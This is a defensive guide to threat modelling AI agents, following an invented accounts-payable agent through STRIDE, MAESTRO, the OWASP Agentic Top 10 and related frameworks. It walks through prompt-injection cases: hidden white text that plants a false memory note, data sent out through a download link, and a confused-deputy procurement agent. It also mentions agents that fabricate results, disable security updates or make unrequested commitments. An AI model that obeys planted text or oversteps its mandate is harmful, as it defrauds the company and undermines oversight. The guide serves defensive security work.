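# Threat modelling for AI agents in company networks, and for the people who rely on them

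## What an AI agent is, what threat modelling asks, and what trust in automation means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and memory that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Companies give agents accounts on their internal systems and let them answer customers, install software updates or process invoices. A threat model is a structured account of what people are building, what can go wrong with it, what they will do about it and whether that was enough. Security teams have made threat models of ordinary software since at least the late 1990s. Threat modelling for agents builds on that practice and on research from aviation and industrial control into how people rely on automated systems. That research is relevant because much of an agent's effect comes from people reading its summaries or recommendations and acting on them.

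Take an invented company with an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads email from suppliers, matches 200 invoices a day to purchase orders, can propose changes to suppliers' bank details, and queues payments for a clerk to approve. (This figure and all others about the company are invented.)

### The parts of an agent

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a mailbox or move money. In joint guidance on agentic AI (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows as the parts that surround the model. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or running code. Memory is information the agent stores during one task and can retrieve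 in a later one. The developer adds standing instructions that describe the job and its limits. Credentials are the passwords, keys or access tokens that give the agent access to the company's systems. An agent identity is the account, keys or tokens under which the agent acts, and it may be the agent's own or borrowed from an employee.

Suppose a packaging supplier emails an invoice for £4,200, which starts a run. Ordinary software around the model combines the standing instructions, the stored notes on this supplier and the email with its attachment into one long text, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the purchase order. The software runs the query under the agent's account, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The amounts agree, but the email also mentions a new bank account, so the model next outputs a request to change the supplier's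 record. Its following output places the payment in the queue with the summary "Invoice matches order, bank details up to date." The process then reaches a human approval step, a point at which an agent's action waits for a person to allow it. The clerk reads the summary and approves. The model generated this sequence of steps one call at a time, without anyone having written it in advance.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Using an agent to prepare payments is hard to reconcile with that advice, and a company that does so anyway relies heavily on the clerk.

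### The four questions

Much current threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. Shostack is a security consultant who previously worked on threat modelling at Microsoft. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he asks people not to reword the questions and gives his reasons for each.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Shostack avoids the word "building" because it pushes a team to analyse the whole system, including parts that nobody intends to change. For the accounts-payable agent, this month's work might be only the new permission to propose changes to bank details. Teams usually answer with a data flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the data moving between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends marking the trust boundaries on it. A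 trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees, such as the public internet and a private network. Data that crosses a trust boundary, as the supplier's email does when it arrives, may need to be checked or blocked.

Shostack worded the next question, "What can go wrong?", loosely so that executives and technical staff could answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat. A team can answer it by brainstorming or by going through a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six kinds of threat.

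A company can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it. To deal with false bank details, the invented company could have the clerk phone the supplier before any change, withdraw the agent's permission to propose changes, accept the occasional loss, or buy insurance against fraud.

Shostack uses "Did we do a good job?" to ask whether the work was both effective and efficient. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, Shostack and fourteen other practitioners ask instead whether the job was "good enough". He grants that this wording suits organisations that are just starting, but objects that it draws attention away from longer-term signs of success, such as less rework and fewer or milder problems in incident reports.

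What a team has at the end varies, but OWASP, a software-security foundation, lists five things that most threat models include. Filled in for the accounts-payable agent, with one invented entry each, they look like this:

| Part of the threat model | Entry for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | Diagram of the mailbox, model, purchase-order database, supplier records, payment queue and clerk |
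| Assumptions that someone can check later | The clerk opens the invoice itself before approving a payment |
| Threats | An outsider who knows a real supplier's name emails a false change of bank account; the agent proposes the change, the clerk approves, and the company pays the outsider |
| Action for each threat | The clerk phones the supplier, on a number already on file, before any change |
| A way to check the model and the actions | Staff send test invoices with false bank details and count the approvals |

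The threat in the table follows Microsoft's advice to state who acts, what must already be true for the attack to work, what the attacker does, and what happens to the people and assets affected. A reader could not tell from "prompt injection" alone what to fix or how serious the problem is.

Technical threat models tend to leave out assumptions like the one about the clerk. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) working draft for people who write web standards, warns that models showing only technical components often miss threats from human error and wrongdoing. It asks modellers to list the people a system affects, what each of them wants from it and how it could harm them. The draft concerns web specifications, and W3C has not endorsed it. Still, the advice fits agents well, because a diagram that omits the clerk has nowhere to record that the clerk might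 approve without looking.

### Where agents strain the older practice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, because agents are still software running on networks. The four questions apply to agents unchanged, but some of the habits people formed when answering them for ordinary software don't suit agents.

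A conventional invoice program treats the text of an email as data, so nothing a supplier types can change what the program does next unless it has a bug. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them. The agencies describe phishing emails with hidden prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They recommend filters and a clear ranking of instructions, but claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many of the common risks. A modeller therefore cannot rely on a trust boundary at the mail server alone, because the supplier's words pass through it into the text from which the model generates the agent's next action.

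The team also learns less from repeating a test than it used to. An agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions, which the agencies attribute to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the agent's environment. A tester who sees the agent reject a suspicious bank account once knows little about what it will do the hundredth time. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day, an error that occurs once in every thousand will turn up about once in a five-day week.

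For ordinary software, the diagram shows the routes that developers built. An agent may chain its tools together in unforeseen sequences, and some agents create further agents to handle parts of a task. A useful diagram therefore has to show what the agent's permissions allow, which is often much more than its designers intended. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule of giving a user or program only the access its current task needs. The agencies describe a scenario in which this rule is not followed. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

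Audit logs also become harder to interpret. The agencies imagine a procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests through it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program with high privileges that someone without those privileges induces to use them on their behalf. These actions all run under the agent's legitimate account, so the audit log looks normal and the company is slow to notice. For this reason, the agencies also warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, meaning someone or something with legitimate access that does harm, on purpose or not. Both scenarios are the agencies' own illustrations, which show how such an attack would proceed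 but not how often one succeeds.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The procurement agent approves payments alone, while the accounts-payable agent has to go through a clerk. Whether that makes the second agent safer depends on what the clerk does with its summaries. Engineers automated cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed, and researchers who studied the results developed terms for describing how people rely on automation.

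Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished several ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. A company that automates invoice matching and gives one clerk 200 summaries to approve each day may be abusing automation in this sense, even if the clerk has made no mistakes.

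Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the person could have known better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. The opposite failure is under-use, as when a clerk ignores an agent's correct warnings about duplicate invoices and pays some of them twice.

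Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

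The phrase "on the task at hand" matters because one system can be good at one job and poor at another. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. The clerk may have good reason to trust the agent to match amounts, having seen thousands of correct matches, but those matches are no evidence about whether a new bank account belongs to the supplier. The agent still reports that the amounts match and that the account is the supplier's in the same two-line summary, in the same confident wording.

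Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a clerk misses a duplicate invoice that the agent overlooked. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking, or despite signs that it is wrong. For example, the agent reports that new bank details are correct, and the clerk approves them even though the sender's address has a letter out of place.

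People can rely too much on a machine they don't fully trust, so warning them about its limits may not prevent such errors. In one of Skitka's experiments, a simulated flight task, student participants knew the aid was fallible and even underestimated its reliability, yet on average they followed about four of its six wrong directives. Ibrahim and colleagues point to other pressures on reliance, such as saving time and reducing workload. A clerk with a long queue can be sceptical of the agent and still approve everything in the queue. A language model's fluent prose could plausibly make automation bias worse, but none of the studies that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) identified had tested this directly.

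### When a wrong output is a security event

OWASP defines a threat as any potential or actual undesirable event, whether malicious or incidental, such as the failure of a storage device. By that definition, an agent's mistake can belong in a threat model even when no attacker caused it. Security teams have traditionally reserved threat modelling for attackers and left wrong answers to whoever handles software quality.

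Not every mistake belongs in a threat model, because a list of them all would be too long to use. A sensible test is whether acting on the agent's output would change something the company is trying to protect, such as its money, its data or who has access to its systems. If the agent misspells a supplier's name in a summary and nothing follows from it, the error is a matter of quality. The wrong account number for the £4,200 invoice passes the test. The model may have misread two digits on a scanned page, or an outsider may have planted a false number in the email. In either case, the clerk sees the same summary and the payment goes to the wrong account.

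The two also belong together in practice, because the clerk's approval is a security control that works only as long as the clerk sometimes says no. Once clerks approve whatever the agent proposes, an attacker no longer has to deceive a person and only needs to influence the text that the agent reads. Clerks can get into the habit of approving without checking after hundreds of correct summaries, even when no attacker is involved.

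## Mapping the agent, its access and the people who act on its output

To answer Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", a security team has to know which agents the company runs, what each one can access and who acts on its output. The team first finds the agents and names an owner and a purpose for each. It then lists their tools, data, memory and credentials, diagrams how data moves between them and marks the trust boundaries.

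### Finding the agents

The company's list of approved AI projects is only a start, because employees also set up agents without asking. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says many of these are set up by trusted staff who want to get through repetitive tasks faster. It advises companies to cover personal accounts too, since company data can reach outside systems through them. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* recommends automatically finding and cataloguing the calls and integrations that connect company systems to language models. A team can also check new service accounts, expense claims for AI subscriptions, and the permissions staff have granted to outside applications. Each of these records has gaps. For example, expense claims will not show an agent that a vendor adds to software the company already uses.

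The search produces an inventory. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers from a company that sells agents, advises listing pilots as well as agents in full use. Each entry records the accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach and the actions it can take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies' joint guidance, recommends comparing the inventory with the live agents from time to time and denying access to any agent or key missing from it. Without that denial, the inventory's completeness depends on people's willingness to fill it in.

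It is uncertain how many companies could produce such an inventory. *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a FedScoop opinion article by Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, cites a bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. According to Barlet, the bulletin found that 44% of organisations surveyed had minimal to no visibility into AI agent activity. The figure probably comes from a survey that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out for DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats. DTEX's press release, *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), reports that "nearly half" had minimal or no visibility and that 44% expected malicious use of agents to increase the risk of data theft. Both answers may have come to 44%, or someone may have confused the two.

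Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners in 354 organisations and finished in September 2025. All the organisations had already suffered at least one material insider incident, so the result may not hold for companies in general. DTEX also reports that only 19% had deployed agents in daily workflows. Some of those who reported poor visibility may therefore have had few agents to see.

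In a survey for the security company Thales of 3,120 security and IT professionals at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, only 39% of companies could fully classify their data (Fortune, 2026). A company that does not know which of its files are sensitive cannot tell which sensitive files an agent can open. In a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by another vendor, Sophos, 71% of organisations had suffered an identity-related breach within a year. Problems with external applications' access and permissions were among the most common root causes, at more than 56% (Security Management, 2026). An agent bought from a vendor is often an external application. Netskope (2026), which sells network security, surveyed 1,253 security professionals and listed continuous visibility into AI activity, including agents' traffic, as one of its four priorities.

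The surveys' sponsors all sell products in this area, and the figures are based on what respondents believed about their own companies. Respondents cannot report agents they have not noticed, so the real gap could be wider than the surveys suggest.

### Purpose, access and identity

A vague purpose makes the rest of the map hard to use. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. If the inventory gives the purpose as "processes invoices", the owner and the security team could disagree about whether this was allowed. The entry "Matches invoices to existing purchase orders and queues payments; makes no new commitments" would clearly rule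 out the renewal.

The team then lists each action a tool allows, because searching a supplier database and changing it carry different risks even when one connection permits both. The team also records all the data the agent's account can open. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. The entry for memory covers who or what can write to it, how long the notes last and which other agents read them. The entry for credentials covers when they expire and who else uses them.

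It also matters whose identity the agent uses. An agent with its own account has whatever access the company gave that account. An agent that borrows an employee's access token may be able to do whatever the token allows that employee to do, and the log may record its actions under the employee's name. OpenAI recommends a separate identity for the agent and a record of the person or system it is acting for. An investigator can then find out who started a task and which agent carried it out.

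### What to add to an ordinary data flow diagram

A diagram of a conventional invoice program would show the mailbox, the program, the databases and the data flows between them. A diagram for an agent also needs to show every source of text that reaches the model, including web pages, replies from tools, stored notes and free-text fields in databases. The modeller notes next to each source who can put text into it. For example, a purchase-order database is inside the company network, but if buyers paste suppliers' messages into its comments field, the agent reads text written by outsiders.

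Other agents belong on the diagram for the same reason. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checks. In another of their scenarios, agents produce made-up results after a partial failure, and agents later in the chain accept them as true. If one agent gives facts to another, the modeller should draw the first agent's sources too. Otherwise a supplier's unverified claim can pass through one agent and appear to the next as an internal record.

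The diagram has to cover everything the agent's permissions allow, so it can grow large. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) ran their own scanning tool on a sample agent with five capabilities, such as web browsing and database queries. The tool listed 24 assets and 169 data flows between them.

Few people would read a diagram with 169 arrows. OpenAI suggests tracing the path from low-trust text to a consequential action and finding the independent check that limits the harm. A team can draw those paths in full and group the rest, but the diagram should still show more than the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures often come from interactions between models, memory, outside services and user interfaces, which makes their causes hard to trace.

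Finally, the diagram should include each person who makes decisions based on the agent's output. An arrow into the person shows what they see, and an arrow out shows what they decide. Beside the arrows, the modeller notes what else the person could check and how many such decisions they make in a day. A manager who moves money based on a weekly figure from the agent is easier to forget than someone with an "approve" button.

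### The accounts-payable agent, mapped

At the invented company, the head of accounts payable owns the agent, and its stated purpose excludes new commitments. An outside provider hosts the language model. Everything in the table below is invented, including the figures.

| Data flow | Who can influence the content | What the agent may do, and under whose identity | Who decides, and what they see |
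|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails and attachments to the agent | Anyone who knows the mailbox address | Read the invoice mailbox; its own account | Nobody checks them first |
| Invoices downloaded from links in emails | The sender and whoever runs the website | Request any web address; its own account | Nobody approves the request |
| Purchase orders to the agent | Buyers, who sometimes paste in suppliers' messages | Read all orders; its own account | Nobody rechecks the comments |
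| "Verified supplier" status to the agent | The purchasing department's agent, which reads forms that suppliers fill in | Read the status; its own account | Nobody in accounts payable rechecks it |
| Notes on suppliers, to and from memory | The agent, drawing on earlier emails | Read and write notes; its own account | Nobody reviews the notes |
| The text of each run to the hosted model | Everyone named in the rows above | Send the text to the provider; the company's key | Nobody reviews each call |
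| Supplier records to the agent, and proposed bank changes back | Everyone named in the rows above | Read 1,200 suppliers' records and propose changes; its own account | The clerk approves the change together with the payment, from a two-line summary |
| Payments to the queue, 200 a day | Everyone named in the rows above | Create payments; the finance manager's access token | The clerk approves each one from the same summary, and can open the invoice |
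| Notices of mismatched invoices to buyers | Everyone named in the rows above | Send internal messages; its own account | The buyer decides whether to dispute the invoice, from the notice |
| Weekly total of payments due | Everyone named in the rows above | Write a report; its own account | The treasurer decides how much cash to keep available, from the total |

The payment system and the supplier database themselves block any payment or change to bank details until the clerk approves it, whatever the model outputs. This limits what the agent can do, but in this invented example the clerk has only about two minutes per payment in a seven-hour day.

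The map also shows arrangements that nobody planned. The finance manager set up the pilot with her own access token, and the agent still uses it to create payments. The token also gives access to the payroll files. None of the agent's tools reads them, but someone who stole the token could. Developers added the download tool because some suppliers send a link instead of an attachment, and they thought of it only as another way to read invoices.

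The most important trust boundaries separate the agent from outsiders' text and from the purchasing agent, and the company from the model provider. Another separates the agent from its memory, since a false statement in Monday's email can become a stored note that the agent reads on Wednesday. The last separates the agent's output from the people who use it. The buyer and the treasurer receive that output without an approval step.

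### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a quick test for agents in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In his account, the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside that someone could use to steal data. An attacker who can get an agent with all three to read their text can trick it into fetching the data and sending it out.

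The accounts-payable agent has the whole trifecta. It has the first two parts because it reads suppliers' bank details and strangers' emails, and its download tool gives it the third. Although the agent cannot send external email, Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, because stolen information can travel inside the request. For example, an email could instruct the agent to download an "invoice" from the attacker's website, using a web address that contains another supplier's account number. The attacker would then have the number, and the clerk would never see the request.

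If the company restricted downloads to a short list of suppliers' portals that outsiders cannot use to collect data, the agent could no longer send data to an outsider and would pass the test. An outsider could still email a false change of bank account and receive the next payment, because that fraud does not require any data to leave. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers data theft but not the other, sometimes worse, results of prompt injection.

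### The Agents Rule of Two

The technology company Meta built on Willison's test. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a supplier's record. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not operate on its own and needs, at a minimum, human approval or another reliable check.

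The accounts-payable agent reads outsiders' emails, opens supplier records and creates payments, so it has all three properties. The clerk supervises payments and bank changes by approving them, but no one supervises the web downloads, so the agent as mapped breaks the rule. If the company restricted downloads as described earlier, it could argue that it complies, and the rule would cover the bank-detail fraud that the trifecta leaves out.

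Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says the rule does not sufficiently protect against some threats, including agents' mistakes, excessive privileges and less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. At the invented company, those threats include the finance manager's token and an accidental misreading of an account number. They may also include a false weekly total that leads the treasurer to keep too little cash available.

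The rule applies "within one session", and an agent's memory can carry information from one session to the next. A new session removes Monday's email from the text that the model receives, but a note based on that email can return. A team that applies the rule should therefore treat notes based on outsiders' text as untrustworthy input.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but later updated *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. He argued that an agent that takes untrustworthy inputs and can change state can do harm even without private data, though Meta's original diagram marked that combination as "safe". For example, an agent that reads a public contact form and books engineers' visits could fill the calendar with false appointments.

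The two tests take a few minutes and work well for deciding which agents to examine first. If an agent fails either test, the team has good reason to stop and redesign. If it passes both, the team still has most of the threat modelling to do, especially where people act on the agent's output.

### Common mapping errors and their signs

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation evaluated the agent's permissions only at first deployment. The agencies describe a similar failure in customer support, where a company gives an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A permission review dated the same day as the launch is an obvious sign of this error. Another is a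 tool whose current functions differ from those listed in the inventory, because OpenAI notes that an update can give a read-only connection the ability to write.

A shared service account hides which agent did what. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged or share between agents. On the map, a shared account often appears as one account name beside several agents. In daily work, nobody dares to replace its key because they don't know what would stop working. The accounts-payable agent causes similar confusion by using the finance manager's token, because an auditor reading the payment log would think the manager had created 200 payments a day.

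If the only trust boundary on a diagram is the one around the company network, the modeller has probably labelled sources by where they are stored. The comments in purchase orders and the "verified supplier" status would both look trustworthy on such a diagram, although some of the content behind each comes from suppliers. The team can correct this by tracing a few pieces of text back to the people who wrote them.

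People missing from the diagram are harder to spot. A diagram that ends in a box labelled "report" or "human review" usually omits who reads the report or what the reviewer sees. One check is to ask around the company who would notice if the agent stopped for a week. At the invented company, the clerk would notice within minutes, and the treasurer would notice when the weekly total didn't arrive. A modeller who had drawn only the payment process would therefore learn to add the treasurer.

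Even an accurate map goes out of date. Leath and Huang found that teams often begin with a careful assessment, then add a tool, edit the standing instructions or connect a new memory store without revisiting it. They recommend a basic scanner as a remedy. They don't sell licences for it, but they built it, and the claims about its benefits are their own. Teams can easily check for the problem without the scanner. If the agent's configuration has changed since the map was last edited, someone needs to look at both.

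## Listing and scoring threats with STRIDE, MAESTRO, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Once a team has a map of the agent, it can turn to Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?" People who answer from memory tend to list the attacks they have read about recently. A threat framework helps them search more systematically. STRIDE lists six kinds of threat to look for at each part of a diagram. MAESTRO splits the system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats. The OWASP Agentic Top 10 is a checklist, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' methods.

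The differences are easiest to see on a single data flow. Take the packaging supplier's £4,200 invoice and new bank account again, but suppose that an outsider sent the email in the supplier's name. White text at the bottom, invisible to a human reader, states that accounts payable has already confirmed the change by phone. The agent stores a note that the account is confirmed, then proposes the change and queues the payment with the same reassuring summary as before. The clerk approves. (All of these details are invented.)

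### STRIDE and ASTRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, whose name comes from the initials of its six categories. The right-hand column applies them to the invented flow.

| Category | Meaning | In the bank-details flow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or system | The outsider poses as the supplier |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | A false note enters the agent's memory, and a false account enters the supplier's record |
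| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because no reliable record ties them to it | The log names the finance manager, whose access token created the payment |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they should not see | A link in the email makes the download tool send out another supplier's account number |
| Denial of service | Someone makes a system slow or unavailable | Hundreds of false requests fill the clerk's queue |
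| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers that nobody gave them | An outsider with no account at the company gets a change of bank details into the approval queue |

A team can find most of these threats without special knowledge of language models. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it lacks the scope for poisoned data, unpredictable behaviour and interactions among agents. The objection seems too strong for poisoned data, since the false note fits under tampering. The real difficulty is that someone who has never heard of indirect prompt injection could go through all six STRIDE categories without realising that text in an email can act as an instruction.

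STRIDE also gives little help with the clerk. In one common version of the method, the team checks people outside the software only for spoofing and repudiation. The team would therefore check whether somebody could pose as the clerk and whether the clerk could later deny an approval. Neither check covers the invented flow, in which the real clerk believes a false summary, approves the payment and admits doing so.

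*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false information in the text or memory the agent works from), unsafe tool use and subversion of the agent's reasoning. A team using this category would look for the white text directly. But all of these are attacks on the agent, so the clerk's trust in the agent still has no obvious place on the list.

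### MAESTRO's layers

Huang proposed MAESTRO to fill gaps in older frameworks. It starts by dividing an agent system into seven layers. Layer 1 is the foundation model. Layer 2, data operations, includes the databases and other data stores the agent uses. Layer 3 is the agent framework, the software toolkit developers use to build the agent, and layer 4 is the infrastructure it runs on. Layer 5, evaluation and observability, covers how people test and monitor the agent. Layer 6, security and compliance, applies to all the other layers. Layer 7 is the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with business applications, users and one another.

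Huang lists threats for each layer. A team sorts the system's components into the layers, works through the lists, and then looks for threats that span layers. Huang names five: supply-chain attacks, lateral movement (an intruder using one part of a system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage and "goal misalignment cascades", in which one agent's distorted goal spreads to others. In his example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and uses that access to plant false data at layer 2, which corrupts the next update of the model at layer 1. The team then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans its response, and keeps monitoring.

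In the invented flow, the white text is a crafted input at layer 1, the false note is data tampering at layer 2, and the proposed bank change is tool misuse at layer 7. Searching by layer also reveals problems that a team following one email might miss. At layer 5, for instance, Huang lists leaks of sensitive information through logs and dashboards. The accounts-payable agent's logs would contain suppliers' bank details, so the team would have to ask who can read them.

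The lists are long, however, and many of the threats do not apply to one invoice agent. Layer 7 includes manipulated marketplace ratings and attacks on how agents are priced. At layer 6, Huang assumes the company also uses AI agents as security tools, but many companies do not.

Over-reliance appears once, at layer 7, as a possible result of an inaccurate description of what an agent can do. If the agent's manual claimed that it "verifies bank details", the clerk might wrongly think the agent had checked who owned the account. That entry does not cover a clerk who has read an accurate manual and still believes a false summary. Huang also describes a "human-in-the-loop" pattern, but the threat there is that an attacker manipulates what people tell the agent so that it learns unwanted behaviour, not that the agent misleads people.

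### OWASP's taxonomy and Top 10

In 2025 OWASP published a detailed taxonomy of agent threats and countermeasures. Its first edition described 15 threats. Two of these concern people directly, since an attacker can overwhelm human reviewers with requests or use an agent to manipulate its user. The Agentic Top 10 followed in December as a shorter guide to the most important risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that hundreds of experts contributed and that OWASP updated the taxonomy to match.

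| Entry | What goes wrong | Does it apply to the invented flow? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text gives the agent someone else's objective | Yes, through the white text |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Yes, when it proposes the false change |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with access it should not have | Yes, because payments run on the finance manager's token |
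| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component from outside alters the agent's behaviour | No, all the components are genuine |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | No, it has no tool for running code |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information steers the agent in later tasks | Yes, through the note that the account is confirmed |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Possibly, if an outsider can also forge the "verified supplier" status |
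| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | No, no other agent on the map reads the changed record |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because they trust the agent | Yes, when the clerk approves |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | No, the agent is still doing its assigned job |

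Of these frameworks, only the Top 10 has a separate entry for over-trust, ASI09. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates it with an example very close to the invented flow. A finance operator approves a fraudulent supplier payment because an AI assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements.

A single email matches five entries in the table, so the number of matching entries is a poor measure of how many separate problems a system has. Teams should also refer to entries by code, because the names vary between documents. Some of Sotiropoulos's slides still use names from the release candidate, such as "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01, so two documents can easily appear to describe different risks when the risk is the same.

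The checklist works less well for simpler fraud. If the outsider leaves out the white text and just lies about the bank account, the agent does its normal job with false information, and nobody has hijacked its goal. ASI09 still applies, but a team that starts with STRIDE would reach the forged sender at the first category. The Top 10 also has no entry for flooding the clerk's queue.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for six of them, and ASI09 is not one of those. Older research on automation bias makes its inclusion reasonable, but the announcement gives less support for it than for goal hijacking or poisoned memory.

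### Attack catalogues and government categories

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under their aims at each stage of an attack, called tactics. Its case studies break down incidents and researchers' demonstrations into sequences of techniques.

A team can write out its own attack in the same form. In the invented flow, the outsider finds out who supplies the company's packaging, sends the email, gets an instruction into the model's input, plants a false note in memory and obtains a payment. At each step, the people who monitor the company's systems can ask what they would see. The outsider's research would leave no trace in the company's logs, but the note would leave one if the software records changes to memory. A catalogue of known methods is less useful for finding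 a new kind of failure, and it does not show how likely an attack is at a particular company.

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance of May 2026 groups risks by what is wrong with the deployment. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote it: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of the other four member countries.

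The agencies describe five categories, each with a scenario:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or someone steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks only at start-up and poor separation between agents.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
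- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components.
- Accountability risks arise when people cannot tell what caused an action. In the agencies' scenario, several agents approve payments together, something goes wrong, and fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent or design choice was responsible.

The accountability category also includes inaccuracy, such as a model giving a plausible answer when it lacks the knowledge. A team using these categories could therefore list an agent misreading two digits on a scanned invoice, an error that doesn't fit naturally into STRIDE because nobody is attacking. But none of the five categories covers a person who believes the agent too readily, and the agencies treat human approval mainly as a safeguard.

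The table compares the results for the invented bank-details flow.

| Framework | What a team would find | What it could easily miss | Is the clerk's trust named as a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Forged sender, altered records, misleading log, flooded queue | Text that acts as an instruction | No |
| ASTRIDE | The same, plus the white text and the poisoned memory | A genuine clerk who believes a false summary | No |
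| MAESTRO | White text, false note, tool misuse, bank details in logs | A plain lie from someone posing as a supplier | Only if someone has overstated what the agent can do |
| Agentic Top 10 | White text, tool misuse, borrowed token, false note, misplaced trust | Forged sender, flooded queue | Yes, in ASI09 |
| Five Eyes categories | Excessive access, unclear responsibility, accidental errors | Forged sender | No |

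### Scoring a threat with AIVSS

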